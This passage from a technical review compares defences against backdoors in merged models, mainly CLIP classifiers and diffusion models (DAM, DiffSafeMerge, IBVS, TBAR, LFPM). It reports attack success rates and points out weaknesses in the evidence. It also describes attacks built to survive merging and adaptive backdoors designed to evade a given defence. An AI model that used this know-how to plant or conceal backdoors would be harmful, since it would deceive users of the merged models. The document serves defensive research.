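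DAM didn't reliably stop the rise in ASR on tasks with clean models either. In the first merge, the SVHN model was clean, but the ASR on SVHN was 47.1% after DAM and 44.7% after Concrete AM. Some tasks also lost more accuracy than the average did. On Cars, accuracy in that merge fell from 75.0% to 69.3%.

In the first merge, Fisher merging had a lower ASR than DAM on the two attacked tasks, at 59.6%. But its accuracy over all six tasks was only 76.3%, so DAM still offered a better compromise between ASR and accuracy. DAM took 35 minutes to produce the merged model on one graphics processor, while merging first and repairing afterwards took 44 to 49 minutes.

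### What the two masks contribute

Yang and colleagues then removed parts of DAM to see which ones mattered. These figures are percentages averaged over all six tasks. The first pair of columns shows results with two backdoored models, and the second pair shows results with four.

| Version | ASR, two backdoored | Accuracy, two backdoored | ASR, four backdoored | Accuracy, four backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
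| Both masks (DAM) | 35.8 | 85.2 | 36.1 | 85.9 |
| Task-shared mask only | 37.7 | 85.9 | 44.8 | 86.6 |
| Backdoor-detection mask only | 37.0 | 80.3 | 40.1 | 80.2 |
| Neither | 37.1 | 85.5 | 40.7 | 85.6 |

Without its two masks, DAM is the same as layer-wise AdaMerging. Compared with AdaMerging, DAM lowered the average ASR by 1.3 points with two backdoored models and 4.7 points with four. Using only the task-shared mask made security worse, especially with four backdoored models, perhaps because training a mask only for accuracy does not reward removing a backdoor.

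Using the backdoor-detection mask alone lowered accuracy by five points and barely changed the attack success rate. But Yang and colleagues say this version amounts to running AdaMerging on disturbed images, so it may not show what a separate backdoor mask could do. Since the full method has only one mask, the table compares different training objectives. The results support using the two objectives together, but they don't show that DAM can locate the weights responsible for a backdoor.

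### Adding clean models helped more than masking

In another test, Yang and colleagues added a clean model for each attacked task and compared DAM with weight averaging. This setup is close to the method of Arora and colleagues, except that the merge covers several tasks. With two backdoored models, two clean ones for the same tasks and four for other tasks, averaging gave an ASR of 29.5% over the six tasks and DAM gave 24.5%. With four backdoored models and four clean counterparts, averaging gave 33.6% and DAM gave 27.1%. DAM was also more accurate, by 2.0 points in the first case and 5.7 in the second.

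DAM won both comparisons, but the extra clean models made a bigger difference than the choice of algorithm. With two backdoored models, adding the clean models lowered DAM's ASR from 35.8% to 24.5%, about the same as the average for the separate clean models. It lowered plain averaging's ASR from 53.8% to 29.5%. A collector who can find a second model for each task would therefore gain more from adding it than from switching from AdaMerging to DAM. The collector wouldn't need to know which of the two models was clean, although the test guaranteed that one was.

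### DAM against an attack made for merging

Yang and colleagues also tested DAM on BadMerging. The average ASR over six tasks rose from 35.8% to 36.4% in the merge with two backdoored models, and from 36.1% to 37.1% in the merge with four. They concluded that DAM successfully defends against this attack.

DAM's results are encouraging, but they are reported only as averages over six tasks, and a rise of 0.6 points in the average could come from a rise of 3.5 points on one task. The DAM paper also doesn't give BadMerging's ASR in the same merges without DAM, so it isn't clear how much of the attack DAM removed and how much would have failed anyway. In the original BadMerging experiments, the attack had an ASR above 90% on nearly every attacked task, including with AdaMerging, which DAM builds on.

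More importantly, BadMerging's designers had never seen DAM. An attacker who expected it could try to build a backdoor that responded to the trigger but not to DAM's disturbances, or one that relied on weights the model also needs for its useful skill, so that DAM couldn't remove it without reducing accuracy. Without a test against such an attacker, DAM's results apply only to attackers who don't know about it.

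### Does it matter which updates the algorithm shrinks?

DAM also works only on classifiers, because it needs class probabilities. *DiffSafeMerge* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for diffusion models, which generate images by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. A backdoored diffusion model produces the attacker's chosen image when the starting noise contains a trigger.

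Unlike DAM, DiffSafeMerge scores each model separately. It divides the network into blocks, removes one model's contribution to one block at a time, and measures how the merged model's output changes on ordinary noisy images and on images with four kinds of artificial disturbance. A block gets a high score if the disturbances strongly increase its effect and that effect points in a similar direction when the models are merged in different proportions. The score is lower if removing the contribution makes the merged model worse at ordinary noise removal.

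DiffSafeMerge then shrinks the suspicious contributions. If $\alpha_i$ is the intended coefficient for model $i$ and $a_{i,g}$ is the suspicion score of its block $g$, the new coefficient is

$$c_{i,g} = \alpha_i\,(1 - \eta\,a_{i,g})$$

subject to a limit on the total change in each block. The algorithm uses the largest strength $\eta$ that keeps the error on a few clean images within 2% of its original value. It doesn't give the removed share to the other models, because one of them might also have a backdoor. The block moves back towards the base model instead.

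Zhang, Guo and colleagues tested 14 merges of two models each, with one or both models backdoored. Plain averaging gave an ASR of zero in 10 merges and 0.2% in another, but between 48% and 100% in the remaining three, all of which were BadMerging attacks. DiffSafeMerge reduced the ASR to zero in all 14. The ASR was also zero against an attacker who knew how DiffSafeMerge's scoring worked. DAM has not been tested against an attacker with that kind of knowledge.

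Control experiments make it doubtful that DiffSafeMerge's scores caused the drop in ASR. In one of the three difficult merges, Zhang, Guo and colleagues tried shrinking everything by the same amount, and shrinking randomly chosen blocks. Both also reduced the ASR to zero. They measured image quality by FID, a statistical distance from real images, so lower is better. FID was 51.7 with uniform shrinking, 57.1 with DiffSafeMerge, and between 56.0 and 94.6 with random shrinking. DiffSafeMerge's scores may therefore at least help to avoid a bad choice of blocks.

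The base model without either model's changes also did better than DiffSafeMerge, with an FID of 52.4. The two models' changes apparently included little worth keeping, so this merge was a poor test of whether a defence can remove a backdoor while preserving a skill. Plain averaging had an FID of 435 in the same merge, so ordinary images were badly damaged and a collector would probably have noticed.

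The strength of the shrinking mattered much more than its target. In that merge, the ASR stayed at 100% up to $\eta = 0.5$, then fell to 0.7% at 0.75 and zero at 1. Dilution would produce such a sudden drop, because the backdoor works until its margin crosses zero. The result also depended on settings that a collector could not check. When Zhang, Guo and colleagues used sixteen clean images instead of eight, the ASR went back to 100%.

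## Can a backdoor be cancelled with another task vector?

Scaling down the weight changes from fine-tuning weakens a model's useful skill as well as its backdoor. If a defender knew the backdoor vector, the part of those changes that creates the backdoor, they could subtract it and keep the skill. But calculating it requires a clean version of the same model, and a defender who had one wouldn't need the backdoored version.

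At least one type of backdoor is an exception because it activates only when a user quantizes the model (stores its weights less precisely to save memory). The defender can compare the weights before and after quantization, and *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) treats the difference as a task vector to counteract. For other backdoors, the defender needs a substitute for the missing vector.

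### Subtracting a backdoor the defender made

Pawlak and colleagues proposed using the vector of a completely different backdoor. They named the method Injection BV Subtraction (IBVS), with BV short for backdoor vector. The defender fine-tunes the base model twice on any labelled image dataset, once normally and once with a simple backdoor, such as one triggered by a white square. The difference between the two models is a backdoor vector $u$, which the defender multiplies by a coefficient $c$ and subtracts:

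$$\theta_{\text{defended}} = \theta_{\text{merged}} - c\,u$$

The defender doesn't need to know the attacker's trigger, target class or training data, or even whether the model has a backdoor. The method relies on different backdoors changing a model's weights in similar ways.

Suppose the attacker's vector and the defender's have the same length and a cosine similarity of $s$. Subtracting $c$ times the defender's vector cancels a share $cs$ of the attacker's, but it also adds an unrelated change $c\sqrt{1-s^2}$ times as long as the attacker's vector. Cancelling the whole attacker's vector takes $c = 1/s$. For BadNets and BadMerging, the attack designed for merging, $s$ was between 0.50 and 0.67. The unrelated change would be 1.1 times as long as the attacker's vector at 0.67, and 1.7 times as long at 0.50. The defender can stop earlier, once the correct label outscores the attacker's label,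 but a stronger backdoor requires more subtraction and so risks more damage to the useful skill.

Pawlak and colleagues tested IBVS on merges of one backdoored model and nine clean ones for the same task. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent. The strengthened attack is their sparse backdoor vector.

| Attack and dataset | No defence | IBVS, coefficient 0.3 (white square) | IBVS, coefficient 0.5 |
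|---|---|---|---|
| BadMerging, ImageNet100 | 84.0 | 66.8 | 50.7 |
| BadMerging, CIFAR-100 | 27.3 | 20.7 | 11.1 |
| Strengthened, ImageNet100 | 99.99 | 99.8 | 99.1 |
| Strengthened, CIFAR-100 | 97.2 | 94.7 | 64.9 |

Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one point in every test. Changing the trigger for the defender's backdoor to a wavelet pattern made little difference in the first row, where the ASR was 65.3% instead of 66.8%.

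IBVS weakened the original attack but had almost no effect on the strengthened one on ImageNet100. The large drop in the last row may be a copying error, because Pawlak and colleagues report identical results after the defence for a slightly weaker version of the attack.

The results varied a lot between architectures. On the larger CLIP model ViT-L/14, IBVS reduced the strengthened attack's ASR from 94.1% to 56.8% on ImageNet100 and from 32.2% to 1.1% on CIFAR-100. On ConvNeXt, it reduced the ASR from almost 100% to 73.0% on ImageNet100 and to 97.0% on CIFAR-100.

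Pawlak and colleagues describe IBVS in their abstract as an "assumption-free defense" that stays effective against unknown backdoors. In an appendix, they call it a simple baseline for further research, not a final solution, and that description fits their results better.

### IBVS in a multi-task merge

Zhu and colleagues later tested IBVS in merges of six models for different tasks, mainly the merge in which a backdoored CIFAR-100 model is used to attack Stanford Cars. After tuning, they used a coefficient of 2.0, up from at most 0.5 in the original tests.

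IBVS lowered the ASR of BadMerging from 98.4% to 64.2%. But average accuracy fell from 63.6% to 42.9%, and accuracy on the satellite images of EuroSAT fell from 62% to 23%. Zhu and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the difficulty of separating the weights that hold the backdoor from those that hold useful skills. A smaller coefficient would probably have done less damage, but it would also have left more of the backdoor. On ViT-L/14, IBVS instead raised the ASR from 85.0% to 90.3%.

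IBVS did much better against LoBAM, the attack for people who have the resources only for LoRA fine-tuning. With the same six tasks, it lowered the ASR from 86.1% to 8.6%, although accuracy again fell by about 20 points. With two other sets of tasks, it reduced ASRs of more than 90% to 19.9% and 9.1%, and accuracy fell by only three and six points. IBVS could therefore help in some merges, but a collector couldn't tell which ones.

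Pawlak and colleagues also say that IBVS adds almost no computation, but Zhu and colleagues found that it took about 3.7 hours, because the defender has to train two models. However, the defender could reuse the same vector for many merges that share a base model, so the added computation per merge might be low.

Research on language models gives some support to the idea that a known backdoor can help remove an unknown one. *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced Locphylax, a method in which the defender adds known triggers to the suspect model. This brings the model's internal representations of the known and unknown backdoors together, and fine-tuning then restores normal answers. The average ASR fell to 4.41%, and accuracy stayed within 0.5% of the original. But Locphylax removes the backdoor by further training, so these results don't show that subtraction alone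 would work.

### Estimating the attacker's own vector

A more accurate vector should cancel more of the backdoor with less damage. In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) estimate one from the suspect model, using a method called TBAR ("Trigger removal by Backdoor ARithmetic").

The defender collects a small set of images that contain the trigger and labels them with the attacker's chosen answer. They then fine-tune the suspect model on these images alone, which strengthens the backdoor. The resulting change in the weights is an estimate of the backdoor's direction:

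$$\hat\tau_t = \theta_{\text{strengthened}} - \theta_{\text{suspect}}$$

Finally, the defender goes back to the suspect model and moves its weights the opposite way:

$$\theta_{\text{cleaned}} = \theta_{\text{suspect}} - \alpha\,\hat\tau_t$$

They choose $\alpha$ by trying increasing values and checking the results on held-out images.

TBAR depends on what Abdelraheem and colleagues call the weight-disentanglement hypothesis. It treats the useful skill and the backdoor as two tasks, one for clean images and one for triggered images, with task vectors $\tau_c$ and $\tau_t$. If $f(x;\theta)$ is the output of a model with weights $\theta$ for image $x$, the hypothesis is that

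$$f(x;\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha_c\tau_c + \alpha_t\tau_t) = \begin{cases} f(x;\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha_c\tau_c) & \text{if } x \text{ is clean} \\ f(x;\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha_t\tau_t) & \text{if } x \text{ is triggered} \end{cases}$$

If each vector affects only its own kind of image, a defender can subtract $\tau_t$ without changing the model's answers on clean images.

To test the hypothesis, Abdelraheem and colleagues found the value of $\alpha$ that reduced the ASR to zero and used $\alpha\hat\tau_t$ as the backdoor's task vector. They treated the rest of the change from fine-tuning as the clean task vector. They then added the two vectors to the base model in different proportions. Over a wide range of proportions, adding one vector rarely changed the model's answers on the other's images.

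This supports the hypothesis, although part of the agreement follows from how they defined the vectors. They had already picked a backdoor vector whose removal disabled the trigger and left most clean answers unchanged. The existence of such a vector is stronger evidence than the agreement.

### How TBAR performs with the real trigger

Abdelraheem and colleagues first tested TBAR on CLIP classifiers for three datasets, with 3% of the training data poisoned. They used three attacks: BadNets; Blended, which mixes noise into the whole image; and WaNet, which slightly warps the image. With 2,000 triggered examples, TBAR reduced ASRs from 91–100% to below 2%, and the models kept about 96% of their accuracy on average. On CIFAR-100 with BadNets, for example, the ASR fell from 99.96% to 0.02% and accuracy fell from 88.8% to 85.6%.

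A vector from one model could also remove a backdoor from another. Abdelraheem and colleagues estimated vectors on an ImageNet model and subtracted them from CIFAR-100 and SUN397 models backdoored with the same triggers. The attack success rate fell below 2% in five of six cases and to 5.1% in the sixth, where accuracy also dropped by 12 points. Subtraction worked on SUN397 even though the trigger there had a different target label.

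These results may help explain why IBVS was less effective. IBVS also uses a vector from another model, but for a different trigger. A vector seems to transfer well between datasets when the trigger is the same, but less well between triggers.

Zhu and colleagues say that backdoors are hard to separate from useful skills in a model's weights, while Abdelraheem and colleagues say the two are disentangled. They disagree less than it seems, because Zhu and colleagues base their explanation on IBVS, a method that doesn't involve examining the attacker's model. A backdoor might be easy to remove once the defender knows its direction, but hard to remove with a rough guess at that direction.

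This kind of removal may work less well on language models. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* found that a backdoor's direction overlapped with directions involved in refusing harmful requests, and that simply removing the backdoor direction from the weights made the model less safe. That study measured directions in the model's activations instead of using task vectors, but TBAR could have the same problem if the overlap also exists in the weights.

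### Reconstructing an unknown trigger

TBAR needs triggered images, but most defenders don't know the trigger. Abdelraheem and colleagues therefore combined it with DECREE, a tool that uses clean images to look for the smallest pattern that gives every image nearly the same internal features. A clean model usually needs a large pattern, so an unusually small one is a sign of a backdoor. On a size scale from 0% to 100%, DECREE's pattern measured 14.7% for clean CLIP, 2.1% for a model with BadNets, 4.5% for Blended and 9.2% for WaNet.

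The defender puts this pattern on clean images to see which class the model predicts, then makes substitute training examples that carry the pattern and are labelled with that class. The defender increases $\alpha$ until the reconstructed trigger stops working. Abdelraheem and colleagues noticed that the real trigger kept weakening after that point, so they usually increased $\alpha$ for another ten steps unless accuracy fell below a limit.

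They tested this on CLIP models trained on 500,000 captioned images, 1,500 of which contained a trigger. CleanCLIP, a rival defence, fine-tunes the model on 100,000 clean examples. The SIG attack adds a faint wave pattern to the image. Each table cell gives the attack success rate (ASR), then clean accuracy on ImageNet, both in percent.

| Attack | No defence | CleanCLIP | TBAR, real trigger | TBAR, reconstructed trigger |
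|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 84.5 / 61.7 | 4.1 / 51.4 | 0.4 / 59.3 | 0.3 / 60.3 |
| Blended | 99.7 / 61.4 | under 0.1 / 51.0 | 0.1 / 60.5 | 0.9 / 55.6 |
| WaNet | 93.1 / 61.3 | under 0.1 / 51.1 | under 0.1 / 60.1 | 0.6 / 56.9 |
| SIG | 99.0 / 61.4 | 5.5 / 51.1 | 0.4 / 59.0 | 5.4 / 55.4 |

With the reconstructed trigger, TBAR removed nearly all of each backdoor and lost less accuracy than CleanCLIP. This is encouraging because Blended, WaNet and SIG alter the whole image, so a small pattern is a poor copy of their triggers. The reconstructed trigger apparently doesn't have to look like the original as long as it affects the same weights. TBAR with the real trigger also better preserved the BadNets model's performance on other tasks, with CIFAR-100 accuracy staying at about 64%, compared with 48% after CleanCLIP.

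Reconstruction failed against BadCLIP, an attack with an optimised patch, because DECREE did not detect the backdoor. A defender who didn't know the trigger would therefore have had no task vector to subtract. With the real BadCLIP trigger, TBAR reduced the ASR on ViT-L/14 from 99.97% to 0.14%, while CleanCLIP left 73.6%. Reconstruction was also less effective for BadNets on ViT-L/14, leaving an ASR of 15.3%.

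For SIG, the model classified images with the reconstructed pattern as "television", but a clean CLIP model did the same, so this was an existing bias. Abdelraheem and colleagues found the attacker's real target, "banana", by checking which class's scores had risen most compared with the clean model. This check requires a trusted copy of the base model.

Gradient ascent, a simpler way to unlearn a backdoor, trains the model to get triggered examples wrong. Abdelraheem and colleagues found that one or two passes through the data could match TBAR, but further training often sharply reduced accuracy. *Don't Shift the Trigger* (Zhao et al., 2026) reports that gradient ascent can also redirect the trigger to other classes instead of disabling it, which ASR doesn't reveal. Abdelraheem and colleagues also judged TBAR by ASR and clean accuracy, so it would be useful to know how often their cleaned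 models classify triggered images correctly.

### Using TBAR on a merged model

A collector could apply TBAR to the merged model. They would need to reconstruct the trigger from that model, fine-tune a copy on images with the trigger, and subtract the resulting change in weights from the merged model.

Abdelraheem and colleagues tested the last part of this process. They backdoored a CIFAR-100 model with BadMerging, an attack designed to survive merging, and merged it with clean models for other tasks. TBAR reduced the ASR to 0.14% in a task-arithmetic merge and 0.05% in a TIES merge, and accuracy fell by about half a point in each.

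They didn't describe reconstructing the trigger for this test, so they presumably used the real one. A collector might find the trigger difficult to reconstruct, because BadMerging uses an optimised patch, as BadCLIP does, and DECREE missed BadCLIP. The collector would also have to search the classes of every task in the merge for the attacker's target. If several models had backdoors with different triggers, the collector might have to find and subtract a vector for each.

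### Adding a model trained to resist triggers

Zhu and colleagues avoid reconstructing the trigger as an image. They call their method Linear Feature Path Minimization (LFPM) and presented it at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The collector merges the models as usual, then trains another model from the same base to classify images correctly despite trigger-like disturbances. Its task vector is the anti-backdoor vector, $\tau_{\text{anti}}$. If $\tau_{\text{merged}}$ is the merged model's weights minus the base model's, the purified model is

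$$\theta_{\text{purified}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + (1-\alpha)\,\tau_{\text{merged}} + \alpha\,\tau_{\text{anti}}$$

This is a mixture of two models, even though it is described as adding a vector, so it also dilutes the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 against BadMerging, keeping half of the merged model's changes, and to 0.8 against LoBAM, keeping a fifth. This would also dilute the useful skills, but the anti-backdoor vector contains some of them because LFPM begins the main stage of training from a merge of the new model and the backdoored one.

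The collector needs no data from the merged models' tasks. Zhu and colleagues trained on a "shadow dataset" of 10,000 labelled images chosen at random from ImageNet. They assume the base model is clean.

Like Defence-Aware Merging (DAM), LFPM needs a substitute for the unknown trigger. It starts by splitting the merged model's features into two parts. CLIP's image half describes each image with a list of 512 numbers, $z$, and LFPM looks for 16 directions among them that contribute little to correct classification. If the columns of a matrix $U$ are these directions, then $P_s = UU^\top$ extracts the adversarial part of the features and $P_c = I - P_s$ extracts the clean part. LFPM chooses $U$ to minimise

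$$\sum_{(x,y)} \big[\mathcal{L}(h(P_c z),\,y) - \mathcal{L}(h(P_s z),\,y)\big]$$

where $h$ is the classifier that turns features into class scores, $y$ is the correct label and $\mathcal{L}$ is the error. The sum is low when the clean part is enough to classify the image and the adversarial part gives the wrong answer. An extra term keeps the 16 directions perpendicular.

Zhu and colleagues justify the split with a short proof. If the class scores are $W^\top z + b$, a change $\Delta z$ in the features leaves every score unchanged only if $W^\top \Delta z = 0$, meaning it is perpendicular to every class's vector. That is possible when there are few classes. But ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and 1,000 vectors will normally span all 512 dimensions, so no direction is perpendicular to them all. The 16 directions therefore probably have a small effect on classification rather than none.

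LFPM then learns a visual prompt, a small set of extra inputs that the network processes along with each image. The image itself stays the same. LFPM adjusts the prompt until it has three effects:

- In the base model, the clean part of the features hardly changes.
- In the merged model, the adversarial part changes a lot.
- The adversarial parts of different images become similar to one another, as they do when a real trigger is present.

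The prompt therefore imitates a trigger's effect on the features without imitating its appearance.

### Training along the path between two models

The best value of $\alpha$ depends on the merge, and the collector can't measure the ASR to find it. Zhu and colleagues therefore want the defence to work along the whole path from the backdoored merged model, at $\alpha = 0$, to the anti-backdoor model, at $\alpha = 1$.

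Building and testing many mixed models during training would be slow, so LFPM uses Cross-Task Linearity, the finding that mixing two models' weights has nearly the same effect as mixing their features. It runs both models on an image with the prompt, mixes their features in several proportions, and trains the anti-backdoor model so that each mixture gives the correct label. If $g(x';\theta)$ stands for a model's features for the prompted image $x'$, the average error over $N$ proportions $t_i$ is

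$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\Big(h\big((1-t_i)\,g(x';\theta_{\text{merged}}) + t_i\,g(x';\theta_{\text{anti}})\big),\,y\Big)$$

Before each update, LFPM also makes a small change to the prompt that increases this error as much as possible, so the model has to resist a range of disturbances instead of a single one. The update combines the anti-backdoor model's gradient (the direction of weight change that alters the error fastest) with a tenth of the backdoored merged model's gradient.

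Zhu and colleagues found that after training, Cross-Task Linearity held only for $\alpha$ from about 0.6 to 1, so they calculated the path error only between 0.9 and 1. Their purified model for BadMerging used $\alpha = 0.5$, which is outside both ranges. Their theory therefore doesn't explain the main result, although the result may still be correct.

They also measured how sharply the error curved in the direction of the merged model. This curvature fell from 5.47 to 0.22 during training, while the squared distance between the two models grew about twentyfold. They took this as evidence that training smooths the path. But they measured the curvature only at the anti-backdoor end, so the middle of the path could be less smooth.

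To compare defences over the whole path, Zhu and colleagues define Path-ASR as the average ASR between its two ends:

$$\text{Path-ASR} = \int_0^1 \text{ASR}(\alpha)\,d\alpha$$

If the ASR stayed at 100% until $\alpha = 0.4$ and then dropped to zero, Path-ASR would be 40%, compared with 10% if the drop came at $\alpha = 0.1$. A low value means the defence works even when the purified model stays close to the merged one, which should also help it keep more of its skills.

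LFPM had the lowest Path-ASR of the defences tested against both BadMerging and LoBAM, across three sets of tasks. But Path-ASR doesn't measure accuracy, so a defence that quickly ruined the model could also get a low score. Path-ASR is useful only alongside accuracy at the values of $\alpha$ that a collector might choose.

### How LFPM compared with other defences

Zhu and colleagues compared LFPM with IBVS and three defences that involve further training. SAU trains the model on perturbed images. SAM and PAM search for weights at which the error stays low even if the weights change slightly. The table shows results in percent for the six-task merge with Cars as the target. "Other tasks" is the share of answers the trigger changed on the other five tasks.

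| Defence | BadMerging: ASR | BadMerging: other tasks | BadMerging: accuracy | LoBAM: ASR | LoBAM: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4 | 69.6 | 63.6 | 86.1 | 58.4 |
| IBVS | 64.2 | 58.5 | 42.9 | 8.6 | 38.8 |
| SAU | 63.0 | 63.9 | 47.0 | 7.3 | 49.2 |
| SAM | 10.0 | 31.2 | 40.6 | 3.2 | 53.7 |
| PAM | 4.4 | 22.0 | 46.7 | 3.1 | 52.2 |
| LFPM | 0.5 | 11.7 | 58.7 | 3.8 | 54.5 |

LFPM had by far the best results against BadMerging. It almost eliminated the attack and kept accuracy 12 points higher than PAM, the defence with the next lowest ASR. The 11.7% ASR for other tasks is averaged over the same five tasks as the other rows. Zhu and colleagues give 9.9%, which also includes Cars, where ASR was very low.

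LFPM defended against LoBAM about as well as SAM and PAM did, with a slightly higher ASR and slightly higher accuracy. However, Zhu and colleagues gave SAM and PAM the prompts that LFPM had learned. The similar results therefore suggest that the prompts account for much of the protection in this case and that LFPM's path training adds little. Without those prompts, SAM and PAM might not have done as well.

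BadMerging's inherent trigger fooled a separate, clean Cars model on 79.3% of images, but the purified model's ASR was only 0.5%, about what random guessing among 196 kinds of car would give. LFPM therefore seems to repair a weakness that clean models share, as well as removing what the attacker added. For inherent triggers like this one, a defence can bring the ASR below the clean-model baseline.

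LFPM lowered accuracy by five points on average, but the loss varied by task. Accuracy fell from 62% to 46% on EuroSAT and from 43% to 33% on traffic signs, but by less than half a point on three of the other four tasks. This may be because ImageNet's photographs resemble satellite images and traffic signs less than they resemble pets or everyday scenes. A collector who cared about an unusual task would need to check accuracy on that task separately.

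Zhu and colleagues tested LFPM with parts removed and found that path training and the combined gradients mattered most for security. In these tests, the ASR was 39.9% without them and 1.1% with the full method. Splitting the features mainly helped accuracy, which fell from 58.7% to 55.2% without the split.

### An attacker who knows about LFPM

Zhu and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack that targets LFPM's feature split and path training. It makes the backdoor's internal features harder to tell apart from clean ones, and trains the backdoor to keep working when the two are mixed.

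| Defence | ASR, ordinary BadMerging | ASR, adaptive attack | Accuracy, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBVS | 64.2 | 80.1 | 44.0 |
| SAU | 63.0 | 99.2 | 54.9 |
| SAM | 10.0 | 32.3 | 41.1 |
| PAM | 4.4 | 18.1 | 49.1 |
| LFPM | 0.5 | 2.4 | 57.1 |

The attack worked better than ordinary BadMerging against every defence, but LFPM still kept the ASR very low. This is better evidence than most merging defences have, since few researchers have tested theirs against an attacker who knows about the method. However, Zhu and colleagues describe the attack as a general benchmark that isn't specific to LFPM. A stronger attacker could run LFPM during training and adjust the backdoor until it survived, but Zhu and colleagues don't report testing this.

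### Other merges and the cost of LFPM

LFPM also worked against two attackers at once. Zhu and colleagues merged six models, including a CIFAR-100 model whose backdoor targeted Cars and an SVHN model whose backdoor targeted CIFAR-10. LFPM reduced the ASR on Cars from 89.5% to 0.7% and on CIFAR-10 from 94.3% to 9.8%, which is about as low as possible with ten equally common classes. Average accuracy fell by only 1.3 points. Handling both backdoors at once is an advantage over TBAR, which might need a separate vector for each.

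The merging rule made little difference. LFPM lowered BadMerging's ASR from more than 96% to about 1% after merging with weight averaging, TIES or a related rule called DELLA, and accuracy fell by three to five points. On ViT-L/14 with task arithmetic, the ASR fell from 85.0% to 0.9% and accuracy from 65.0% to 61.9%. With two other sets of tasks, accuracy changed by less than two points and rose in three of the four tests.

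LFPM took about 19 minutes, compared with 14 for PAM and 18 for SAM. It used about 11 gigabytes of graphics memory, more than twice as much as either, because it has to keep the backdoored merged model available during training. Its time and memory use don't grow with the number of models in the merge, since it works on the merged model.

No independent group seems to have replicated these results yet. Zhu and colleagues don't include TBAR in their comparison, so it isn't clear which method would suit a collector who could reconstruct the trigger. They also don't explain how they chose $\alpha$ for each attack, so a collector has only the published values.

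All of their tests used CLIP image classifiers. LFPM could probably work with other image classifiers that accept visual prompts, but it would need changes for a model that writes text. Such a model has no short list of classes for separating clean features from adversarial ones, and an attacker could want many kinds of answer.
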